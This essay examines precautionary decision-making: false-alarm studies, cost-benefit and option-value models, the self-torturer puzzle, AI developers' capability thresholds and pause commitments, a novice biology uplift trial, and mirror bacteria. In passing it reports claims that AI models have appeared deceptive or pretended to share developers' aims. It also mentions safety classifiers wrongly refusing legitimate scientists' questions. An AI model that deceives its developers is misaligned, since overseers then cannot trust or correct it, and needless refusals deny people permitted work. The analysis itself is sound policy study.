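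It is weaker evidence about how often false alarms happen. The definition puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an alarm was false, so the 32 undecided cases aren't counted as false alarms, even though some may turn out to be harmless. Without those cases and the other ambiguous categories, 32 alarms remain, of which 4, or one in eight, were false. The definition also leaves out false alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. For example, many British parents refused the MMR vaccine because of a supposed link to autism that large studies later failed to find.

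Hansen and Tickner also say that false alarms are few compared with ignored warnings, but they did not count the ignored warnings in a comparable way. They cite an earlier volume whose case studies were all ignored warnings. They also suggest that regulators already try hard to avoid false alarms. If so, a low count is to be expected and is weak evidence of how many false alarms a more precautionary policy would produce. The volume as a whole leans towards precaution. A later chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, blames resistance to it on vested interests and on scientists who demand very strong evidence.

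Hansen and Tickner searched only for environmental and health cases, which is the main limit on applying their findings here. Nearly all of their 88 alarms concern substances, products or practices that already existed, so researchers could test them on rats or compare people who had used them with people who had not. Nobody can do that with a technology that does not exist yet. Neither recombinant DNA research nor self-copying machines appears on their list. By their criteria, the NIH rules would probably count as a false alarm for most of the experiments they covered, and the machines would fall under "no regulation followed".

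A false alarm can also follow from a sensible decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which killed 40 to 50 million people. One soldier died. Several theories of flu cycles pointed to a new epidemic, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing one. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was an overreaction given what scientists knew. One has to judge it by the gains and losses officials should have expected.

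### When acting now is worth the cost

A simple rule says to act now if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *d*.

*p* is the chance that the harm will occur if nobody acts, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *r* is the share of that loss that the measure would avert. The left side is therefore the average loss averted. On the right, *c* is the cost of the measure and *d* is the good people forgo elsewhere by attending to this harm.

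Suppose the loss would be 1,000, in any unit, and a measure costing 5 would avert 30 per cent of it, or 300. If the measure displaces no other work (*d* = 0), it is worth taking when the chance of the loss, *p*, is above 5 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 per cent. If it takes people away from work worth 10 (*d* = 10), the break-even chance rises to 15 ÷ 300, or 5 per cent.

The distraction argument is a claim that *d* is large. In this example, someone who thinks the chance of harm is 3 per cent should act if nothing is displaced but not if *d* is 10. Surveys have found little sign that reading about distant AI risks reduces concern about present ones, but they provide less evidence about officials' time, which may be where *d* is largest. The value of *d* should include only losses that *c* leaves out, such as the attention of a minister or a scarce specialist. If *c* already reflects what the money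 could have bought, including it in *d* would count the same loss twice.

Some measures have side benefits, which reduce *d* and can make it negative. The swine flu programme led to a national system for monitoring disease and to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. Hansen and Tickner give such benefits considerable weight. They are right to count them, but the same money might have produced more if spent directly on monitoring and research.

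The swine flu programme also allows a rough calculation with real costs. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million. The 1968 pandemic, the milder of the previous two, had cost the United States about $3.9 billion in deaths, illness and lost work. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth starting as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7 per cent. The final bill, including lawsuits, was roughly $224 million, which raises the break-even chance to between 11 and 12 per cent. Ford's advisers plainly thought the chance was higher.

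Officials had less excuse for continuing the programme as evidence emerged that the disease might be mild. British researchers injected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms. A monkey study also suggested a mild disease. Both results should have lowered officials' estimates of *p* and *L*. The director of the Center for Disease Control, David Sencer, said that officials reconsidered the programme three times, but they suspended it only in December. By then they had vaccinated 40 million people and received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. The syndrome was several times more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people.

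### What waiting is worth

The rule above compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait for better evidence before deciding. Suppose that *d* is zero, the chance of harm is 10 per cent, the loss would be 1,000 as before, and a later signal will settle whether the harm is coming. People who act now pay for the measure whether or not the harm is real, while those who wait pay only if the signal shows that the harm is coming, though the measure may do less good by then.

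| Measure | Cost | Share averted if taken now | Value now | Share averted after the signal | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 40 | 30% | −10 | 25% | 21 |
| Preparation | 5 | 30% | 25 | 5% | 4.5 |

If people restrict the technology now, they have a one-in-ten chance of averting 300, which is worth 30 on average but costs 40, for a net loss of 10. If they wait, they have a one-in-ten chance of gaining 250 − 40 = 210 and otherwise spend nothing, so waiting is worth 21 on average. Preparing now is worth 30 − 5 = 25 on average, while waiting to prepare gives a one-in-ten chance of gaining 50 − 5 = 45, or 4.5 on average.

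Waiting is better than acting now when

*c* × (1 − *p*) > *p* × *L* × (fall in *r*).

The left side is the average saving in cases where the harm would not have occurred, and the right side is the average protection lost in cases where it would. For the restriction, the saving is 36 and the loss is 5. For the preparation, the saving is 4.5 and the loss is 25, and even a fall in *r* from 30 to 25 per cent would be enough to make waiting slightly worse. It is usually better to delay an expensive measure that works almost as well later, and to start early on a cheap one that takes years to have any effect.

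Preparation and restriction can be timed separately. If they avert separate parts of the loss, preparing now and keeping the restriction in reserve is worth 25 + 21 = 46, compared with 15 for doing both now and 25.5 for postponing both. Much of the disagreement between people who would act early and people who would wait is therefore about the wrong choice, that of a single time for both measures, since each side may be right about a different one.

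The value of waiting also depends on the signal. If the signal arrived in time in only half the cases, the two values would fall by half, to 10.5 and 2.25, and if nobody was looking for it, they would be zero.

In 1976 one of the government's vaccine advisers made such a proposal. He suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, because he was wary of putting foreign material into 200 million people. Sencer and a few others discussed the idea in a break and rejected it because they thought people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. They had some evidence from 1957, when only about a quarter of the doses had reached anyone before the epidemic took hold. In the terms used here, they expected *r* to fall sharply, but the committee never properly discussed how far it would fall or whether faster distribution could have kept it up. Since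 the epidemic never came, a stockpile would have avoided most of the injuries.

The economics behind this goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which examines whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it is worth undeveloped. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the model with two periods. The government can develop the land now or keep it wild and choose again later, but it cannot undo development.

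Suppose the land will be worth 6 in the second period if developed, and either 0 or 10 if wild, with equal chances. A government that expects to learn nothing compares the averages, 6 and 5, and chooses development. A government that will learn the wild land's value before choosing can take 10 if the land proves valuable and 6 if it does not, for an average of 8. The difference of 2 is the *option value* of keeping the land wild. The government should develop now only if doing so adds more than 2 in the first period. In general, option value is the average of the larger outcome minus the larger of the averages, E[max] − max E, which is never negative.

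Fisher and Hanemann use the example of a wild perennial relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of western Mexico. With partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.1 billion and of preserving it at $0.8 billion. Even so, the chance to learn whether breeders could use the plant was worth $328 million, and a government that ignored that value would develop the land too readily.

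Option value does not always favour putting off regulation. In the table, waiting has an option value of 4.5 for the preparation, but people give up 25 to get it. The value also belongs to whichever choice can be undone, which may be the regulation. Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions rests on a similar idea. A government can lift a ban on spray cans in a year, but nobody can remove CFCs from the stratosphere. The costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as the OECD points out. A company that has built a factory for CFC substitutes cannot get its money back if the danger turns out not to be real.

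Fisher and Hanemann also assume that people learn equally fast whether or not they develop the land. That is reasonable for a plant that botanists can study where it grows, but many technologies reveal their risks only when someone tries them. To test the mouse virus, the NIH scientists had to put its DNA into bacteria, the kind of experiment people were worried about. A complete ban would have preserved the option of going ahead later but prevented people from gathering the evidence needed to decide. Asilomar's graded precautions let people learn at lower risk.

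### Which possibilities deserve a probability

If *L* is large enough, almost any *p* justifies action. With a loss of one million instead of 1,000, the break-even chance for the measure costing 5 falls from 1.7 per cent to about one in 60,000. For a technology that does not yet exist, nobody can tell whether the chance of such a loss is above or below that. Someone who can imagine a big enough disaster could therefore justify almost any measure, unless there is some way to decide which possibilities to take seriously.

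The Swedish philosopher Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, deals with arguments that rely on a bare "can": nanotechnology can lead to disaster, so people should not develop it, or it can cure disease, so they should. He does not dismiss all of these. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, the warning that it might be loaded is reason enough to stop, even if nobody has grounds for thinking it is. But almost any action can start a chain of events that ends in a war. People also tend to notice the possibilities that suit the view they already hold. Hansson proposes two tests:

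- *Alternative effects.* Could the technology just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much? Insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that prevents wars.
- *Alternative causes.* Is the same effect just as plausible without the technology? Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might almost any useful technology that got the money instead.

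Hansson names self-copying nanomachines among the feared possibilities but does not apply the tests to them. Under the test of alternative effects, a supporter could say that nanomachines might save humanity by clearing a deadly virus from people's blood. Without a design for either machine, nobody can say which is more plausible, so Hansson's rule treats them as equally plausible. The fear of self-copying nanomachines, known as "grey goo", therefore fails as an argument against nanotechnology as a whole. It is a stronger argument against machines that copy themselves in the open environment, because a medical device would not need that ability and people would lose little by giving it up.

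Engineered microbes can already copy themselves, so a runaway replicator from biology seems at least as plausible as one from nanotechnology. That weakens the case for singling out nanotechnology but does not remove it, because nanotechnology could still add to the total danger. An alternative cause defeats an argument for concern about a technology only if giving up that technology would leave the total danger about as large as before.

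A possibility that passes both tests deserves further study, but the tests don't assign it a probability. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) describes a later procedure that adds a scientific evaluation and asks whether the danger is new, unlimited in space or time, or likely to disturb a complex system. Self-copying machines would rank high for seriousness, but a scientific evaluation by the British academies in 2004 found no evidence that anyone was close to building them. That supports watching the field and perhaps repeating the review from time to time, which would cost very little.

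The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a different route in 2006, by asking when people may ignore probabilities and look only at the worst case. The rule for doing so is *maximin*: choose the option whose worst outcome is best. On its own this is far too cautious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it would prefer an option that pays 7 or 6 to one that pays 15 or 5, even if the lower payment had only a 1 per cent chance. The averages would then be about 7 and 15. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

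1. People cannot know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

CFC spray cans met these conditions reasonably well in the late 1970s. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss were uncertain. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. People gave up little, because they could use pumps, sticks or other gases instead. A large rise in ultraviolet light would have meant more skin cancer and damage to crops. The threat was realistic because scientists had measured CFCs in the air and studied the chlorine reactions in the laboratory, although nobody had yet observed a fall in ozone.

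Refrigerators met the second condition less clearly, because people care a great deal about safe food and good substitutes were not ready. The American government made the same distinction when it banned spray cans but not refrigerators. Gardiner's conditions also explain why the falling estimates should have given little comfort. The 1984 figure was the lowest of the three, and British scientists reported the Antarctic hole the next year.

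Much depends on Gardiner's condition that threats be realistic, and applying it requires some standard of evidence. If observed harm were the only standard, no early alarm would pass. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept modelling, simulation and historical comparison, as well as observed harm, as evidence about AI. Shared standards for such evidence would help, but Gardiner's conditions do not provide them.

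Other philosophers doubt that one rule can cover every sensible precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) allows people to give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else, and justifies this by aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities.

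Two cautious rules can lead to opposite decisions. In an example from Hansson, a lake is dying and nobody knows whether adding iron acetate would save it, make no difference or come too late. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as a loss of 5. Maximin favours adding nothing, because the worst case is then a loss of 12 instead of 17. Minimising regret, which is the gap between the result and the best one available in hindsight, favours adding the chemical. The greatest regret from adding it is 5, for treating the lake needlessly, while the greatest regret from doing nothing is 7, for letting the lake die when the treatment would have worked.

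In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects more broadly that the strong form of the principle, which requires regulation until someone proves an activity safe, gives no guidance because every course carries some risk. Regulating, doing nothing and every option in between might do harm, so he argues that the principle forbids them all. He thinks it seems to work only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is kind, notice dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities and miss the wider effects of a rule.

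In 1974 nobody could prove that recombinant DNA experiments were safe, so the strong precautionary principle would have forbidden them. Without those experiments, doctors would have gone on treating children who lacked growth hormone with hormone taken from the pituitary glands of corpses. Some of that hormone carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and more than 200 recipients worldwide eventually died of it. The version made by engineered bacteria, which replaced it from 1985, was safer than the natural product.

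The objection does not apply to weaker versions of the principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein himself accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify spending money to prevent it. The scientists at Asilomar were not paralysed, because they compared several levels of precaution and asked how much research would be lost under each. The inequality requires roughly the same comparison, with *c* and *d* stated explicitly so that people can dispute them.

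Sunstein advises taking a wider view of the risks, which would have helped to some extent in 1974. A careful review could have counted the benefits of cheaper insulin or purer vaccines, but not the deaths from contaminated growth hormone, because doctors first recognised the link between the hormone and those deaths in 1985.

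## Setting thresholds before they are reached

People who prepare now and keep a restriction in reserve have to decide what would make them use it. If they leave that decision until later, each new advance may look too small to justify acting. A threshold set in advance avoids this problem, but nobody can show that it is in exactly the right place, and the people who set it can change it.

### The self-torturer

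In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try any setting, but he must then return to his current one and either stay there or move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each move seems to earn him money without adding pain. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return it all to have the device turned off.

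The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. If he judges each move separately, he will go all the way to 1,000. Quinn's advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. His reason, quoted by White (2015) in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, was that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the facts.

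The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). She argued that a single person, or a group in complete agreement, could do the same environmental damage that people often explain as a conflict of interest, in which each polluter gains while others bear most of the harm. Her reason was that each act of pollution brings a benefit and makes a negligible difference by itself. If her argument also holds for a technology that advances in small steps, ending the rivalry between companies or countries would not be enough to make anyone stop in time.

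The self-torturer can try the higher settings before he commits himself, so he knows what he is trying to avoid. Nobody can try a later stage of a technology in advance, so people have to set its thresholds using estimates.

### Why an inexact line can still be a good one

If it is reasonable for the man to stop at 300, stopping at 301 seems just as reasonable, and it pays $10,000 more. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26. She seems to have done nothing irrational, so it is hard to see why she should have kept to 25.

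They compare avoiding severe pain to writing a good book. No particular hour of work is necessary, and the writer would often rather do something else, but a writer who gave in every time would never finish. A sensible person must therefore pass up what looks best at the moment often enough to reach the goal, though no rule determines exactly when. On this view, a stopping point can be reasonable even if it isn't the only right one.

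In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson says he would accept an occasional ache in his arm for £50,000, and that £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable. He thinks the target of limiting global warming to 2°C is similarly inexact, because science supports a figure near that but does not rule out one slightly higher or lower. He thinks people and governments should keep to the agreed target anyway, because judging each policy by its own tiny effect on the climate is the same mistake as judging each turn of the dial by itself.

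Other philosophers deny that the steps are harmless. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine the man keeping a record of how he describes each setting. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the extra money. Suppose he would pay $20 million to escape setting 1,000. The average step then does $20,000 worth of harm in return for $10,000, even though he cannot feel the difference. On this view there is a best place to stop, though he may not be able to identify it.

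Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels, and that some harms have no tipping point. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, the thousandth is no harder to justify than the first. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), Elson doubts that their case differs from the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If it doesn't, the puzzle may be about vague words and give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

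Both sides agree that the man goes wrong if he takes every step, but their views have different implications for moving a line. If there is a best stopping point, new evidence about where it lies is a good reason to move the line. If there is only a range of acceptable points, moving the line once within that range does no harm, but a habit of moving it whenever he gets close takes him to setting 1,000.

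White raises another problem with Quinn's advice. A man who never made a plan and went all the way to 1,000 has broken no promise to himself, but he has plainly made a mistake. White concludes that people should judge his choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt, whether or not he adopted one. By that standard, a company that never sets a threshold, or drops the one it had, can still be criticized for going too far.

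### The parts of an advance commitment

An *advance commitment* is a stated promise to take a given measure if a given threshold is reached. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through an example in detail. The idea predates the paper, which Karnofsky called a primer. He had helped METR develop it in 2023, and the first companies published policies late that year. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, also credits the researcher Paul Christiano and the British government. Karnofsky had a stake in the subject because he was married to the president of Anthropic, as he disclosed.

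His example has five parts:

1. *The harm.* An AI model could act as an expert adviser and so greatly increase the number of people able to make chemical or biological weapons.
2. *The capability.* The model could guide someone without relevant expertise well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10 per cent, for someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.
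3. *The test.* Ideally, researchers would give novices the model and see whether they could make the weapon. Since nobody can safely do that, researchers can use a harmless microbe that poses similar difficulties, or just ask the model questions about biology.
4. *The safety margin.* The developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that the model has it.
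5. *The measure.* The developer releases the model only in ways that prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and stores the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this does not release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development as the threshold approaches.

People can agree on such a promise even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who think it will arrive soon will expect protection soon, and those who doubt it will ever arrive will expect to pay for little more than tests.

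The margin needed between the trigger and the dangerous level depends on how often developers test and what they do when a model reaches the trigger. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six. A model just below the trigger at one test could be at 2.8 times the trigger level by the next. If the developer then pauses, setting the trigger at about a third of the dangerous level is enough. If it keeps improving the model during the eight months it needs to build protection, the capability could reach 11 times the trigger level, so the trigger would have to be at about an eleventh of the dangerous level. A developer that commits to pausing can therefore set its trigger much closer to the dangerous level.

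Easy tests limit how precisely a developer can set a threshold. A model that fails easy biology questions would probably be little help in making a weapon, but passing doesn't show that it could guide a novice through laboratory work. Once a model passes, the developer has to run harder tests or admit that it does not know whether the model could give that guidance.

Karnofsky also thinks these commitments work best where people can prevent a small number of separate catastrophes. He suggests that noticing and reacting may work better for harms that build up through many smaller incidents. That seems too pessimistic for pollution, because governments can count the accumulated emissions and set a limit, but it is more persuasive for harms that nobody has found a way to count.

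### How AI companies have used thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. As Karnofsky describes it, the company could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if its risk was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the grades to two: High, for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical, for models that could introduce new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

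Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Level 3 required stronger protection against theft and misuse for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. The company promised to pause release and development when necessary to keep these commitments.

The companies' own announcements and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) show that they have often treated a threshold as reached without establishing that it was:

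| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Level 3, for weapons | Could not clearly rule it out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, for biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, but treated as High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, for cyber attack | Treated as High as a precaution |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, for cyber attack | Could not rule it out, then confirmed it on 1 September |

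This is how Karnofsky's safety margin is supposed to work. Requiring evidence of safety, rather than proof of danger, gives a developer a reason to test well instead of rewarding it for testing badly. But "cannot rule it out" could remain true of every new model for years, so it is a poor guide to how close the danger is.

Both companies that made the 2025 designations launched their models on the day they announced the precautions, because they had prepared the safeguards beforehand. Karnofsky had hoped for this, since an approaching threshold gives a company a reason to hire security staff early. Anthropic said publicly that several of its teams had greatly increased hiring to prepare for Level 3. These cases are good evidence that thresholds can lead companies to build protections, but they provide almost no evidence that a company would give up a product to comply with a threshold.

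OpenAI's model Astra was a harder test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters. On 3 September, two days after confirming that Astra had reached that level, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyber attacks, and it limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Whether the release fits the 2023 rule depends on how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI graded models after taking safeguards into account. The threshold also did not prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing, more than three weeks before the announcement.

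### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The new version dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead and the danger will be no smaller. Karnofsky anticipated this in 2024 and suggested that early commitments include an "escape clause" in case a developer without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. He also warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and hoped that regulation would follow once the methods had matured.

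Leading AI companies usually have close rivals, so an exception for close rivals leaves little of the promise. Quinn's condition makes the change harder to defend, because competition was not new in 2026. Anthropic has a better defence if it had expected governments or competitors to adopt similar limits and they did not, because its original strategy would then, in Quinn's terms, have failed to anticipate the facts. Even so, a developer that will not pause needs a wider safety margin than one that will, so it should act at a lower level of capability.

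*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that people behave as though they had made commitments several years ago. It suggests that someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI models have now done such things or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause. This resembles White's view that a person can be bound by a plan he ought to have made. The weakness is that the post's thresholds were chosen with knowledge of which ones AI had crossed. A fair version would use thresholds that people actually proposed in 2020, including any that now look misguided.

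People have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to plan for changing both their values and what they measure. For example, AI rules often base thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, which becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. But a company may call a change an improvement when it only wants to avoid keeping its promise.

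One safeguard is to make changes public. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers of advanced AI models to follow the safety frameworks they publish and, if they make a material change, to publish a justification within 30 days. A company can still weaken its framework, but it has to disclose the change. A regulator or outside body with the power to refuse changes would offer more protection, especially once a model is close to a threshold.

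### The novice biology trial

The 2025 biology designations rested mainly on tests of the models and on limited trials with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to the laboratory one Karnofsky had described. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76). Over eight weeks, participants could spend up to 156 hours on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials, received no scientific instruction and had to choose their own supplies from an inventory.

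The trial started five weeks after Anthropic's designation and included Claude Opus 4. GPT-5, which OpenAI also treated as High for biology, became available to participants in August. The researchers used versions without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI access (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI access also got further on average, with a higher share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

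After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to pool the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction, no effect and more than a doubling. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

These results make a very large average benefit unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants may also have got less help from the models than they could have. Two fifths of those with AI access never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more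 helpful than any single model.

The trial was also easier than making a weapon in some ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. It was harder in others, because a determined attacker could study at home, get help from other people and work for longer than eight weeks. Karnofsky's suggested threshold was a 10 per cent chance of success in six months. The trial's rate of 5.2 per cent is lower, but it measures success at a different task, and with only 77 people the uncertainty runs from about 2 to 13 per cent.

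Hong and colleagues give a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models had reached the biology thresholds, but they do not show that the companies were wrong to take precautions. The companies had said only that they could not rule the capability out, and a trial this small could not rule it out either. The case for the precautions depends on how burdensome they were. They mostly required security work and led to some questions from legitimate scientists being wrongly refused, which seems justified if there was even a small chance that the models would help someone cause an epidemic. The results would count more heavily against a more burdensome measure, such as halting all development.

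Realistic tests can also be slow. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after the companies had released newer models. A company that waited for this kind of evidence before every release would be much slower than its competitors, but if it never gathered such evidence, it would have to rely on tests that Hong and colleagues suspect overstate how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory.

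### Mirror life

Biologists have faced a similar choice about mirror bacteria, a technology much further from completion. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

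In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, against making a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules and cut up their proteins with enzymes that fit those shapes. A mirror bacterium might escape much of this defence in people, animals and plants. Viruses that attack bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. If it could live on nutrients whose molecules are the same as their mirror images, it might spread widely, and nobody would know how to remove it.

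The scientists thought a mirror organism was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. They still recommended that nobody pursue one, and that funders refuse to support the work, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks.

This commitment is simpler than those of the AI companies because it rules out building the organism at all. The group did not trust engineered safeguards, such as making the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, since these might fail or someone might remove them. People would also give up little, because chemists can already make small mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. These molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

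Scientists largely agree about the finished mirror organism, but since 2025 they have disagreed about how far research toward it should go. That research starts with mirror proteins and short pieces of mirror DNA, and continues with enzymes that copy mirror DNA. A later step is a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins. It could produce large mirror proteins far more easily than chemists can today, which would help to develop drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

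Someone who wants a wide safety margin would therefore stop before making a mirror-image ribosome. The 2024 article suggested considering controls on some of the enabling technologies, so that anyone who tried to make a mirror bacterium would still face several hard problems. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 for continuing research on mirror molecules. He thinks a mirror organism is a long way off and that broad restrictions would sacrifice useful science.

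The dispute over where to stop work on mirror life resembles the self-torturer's problem, because each mirror molecule is harmless and may be useful, while the last step could be catastrophic. A line at the living mirror cell would be easy to define but would leave little time to react if someone ignored it. A line at the mirror ribosome would leave more time but could delay new medicines. An even earlier line would affect people with no interest in mirror life, such as biologists trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. If they succeed, others might be able to repeat the process with mirror parts.

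The choice will probably become harder if researchers postpone it. Few people's incomes or careers now depend on a mirror ribosome. If companies were already using one to make profitable drugs, a proposal to stop there would meet much the same resistance as a proposal to pause a leading AI model.
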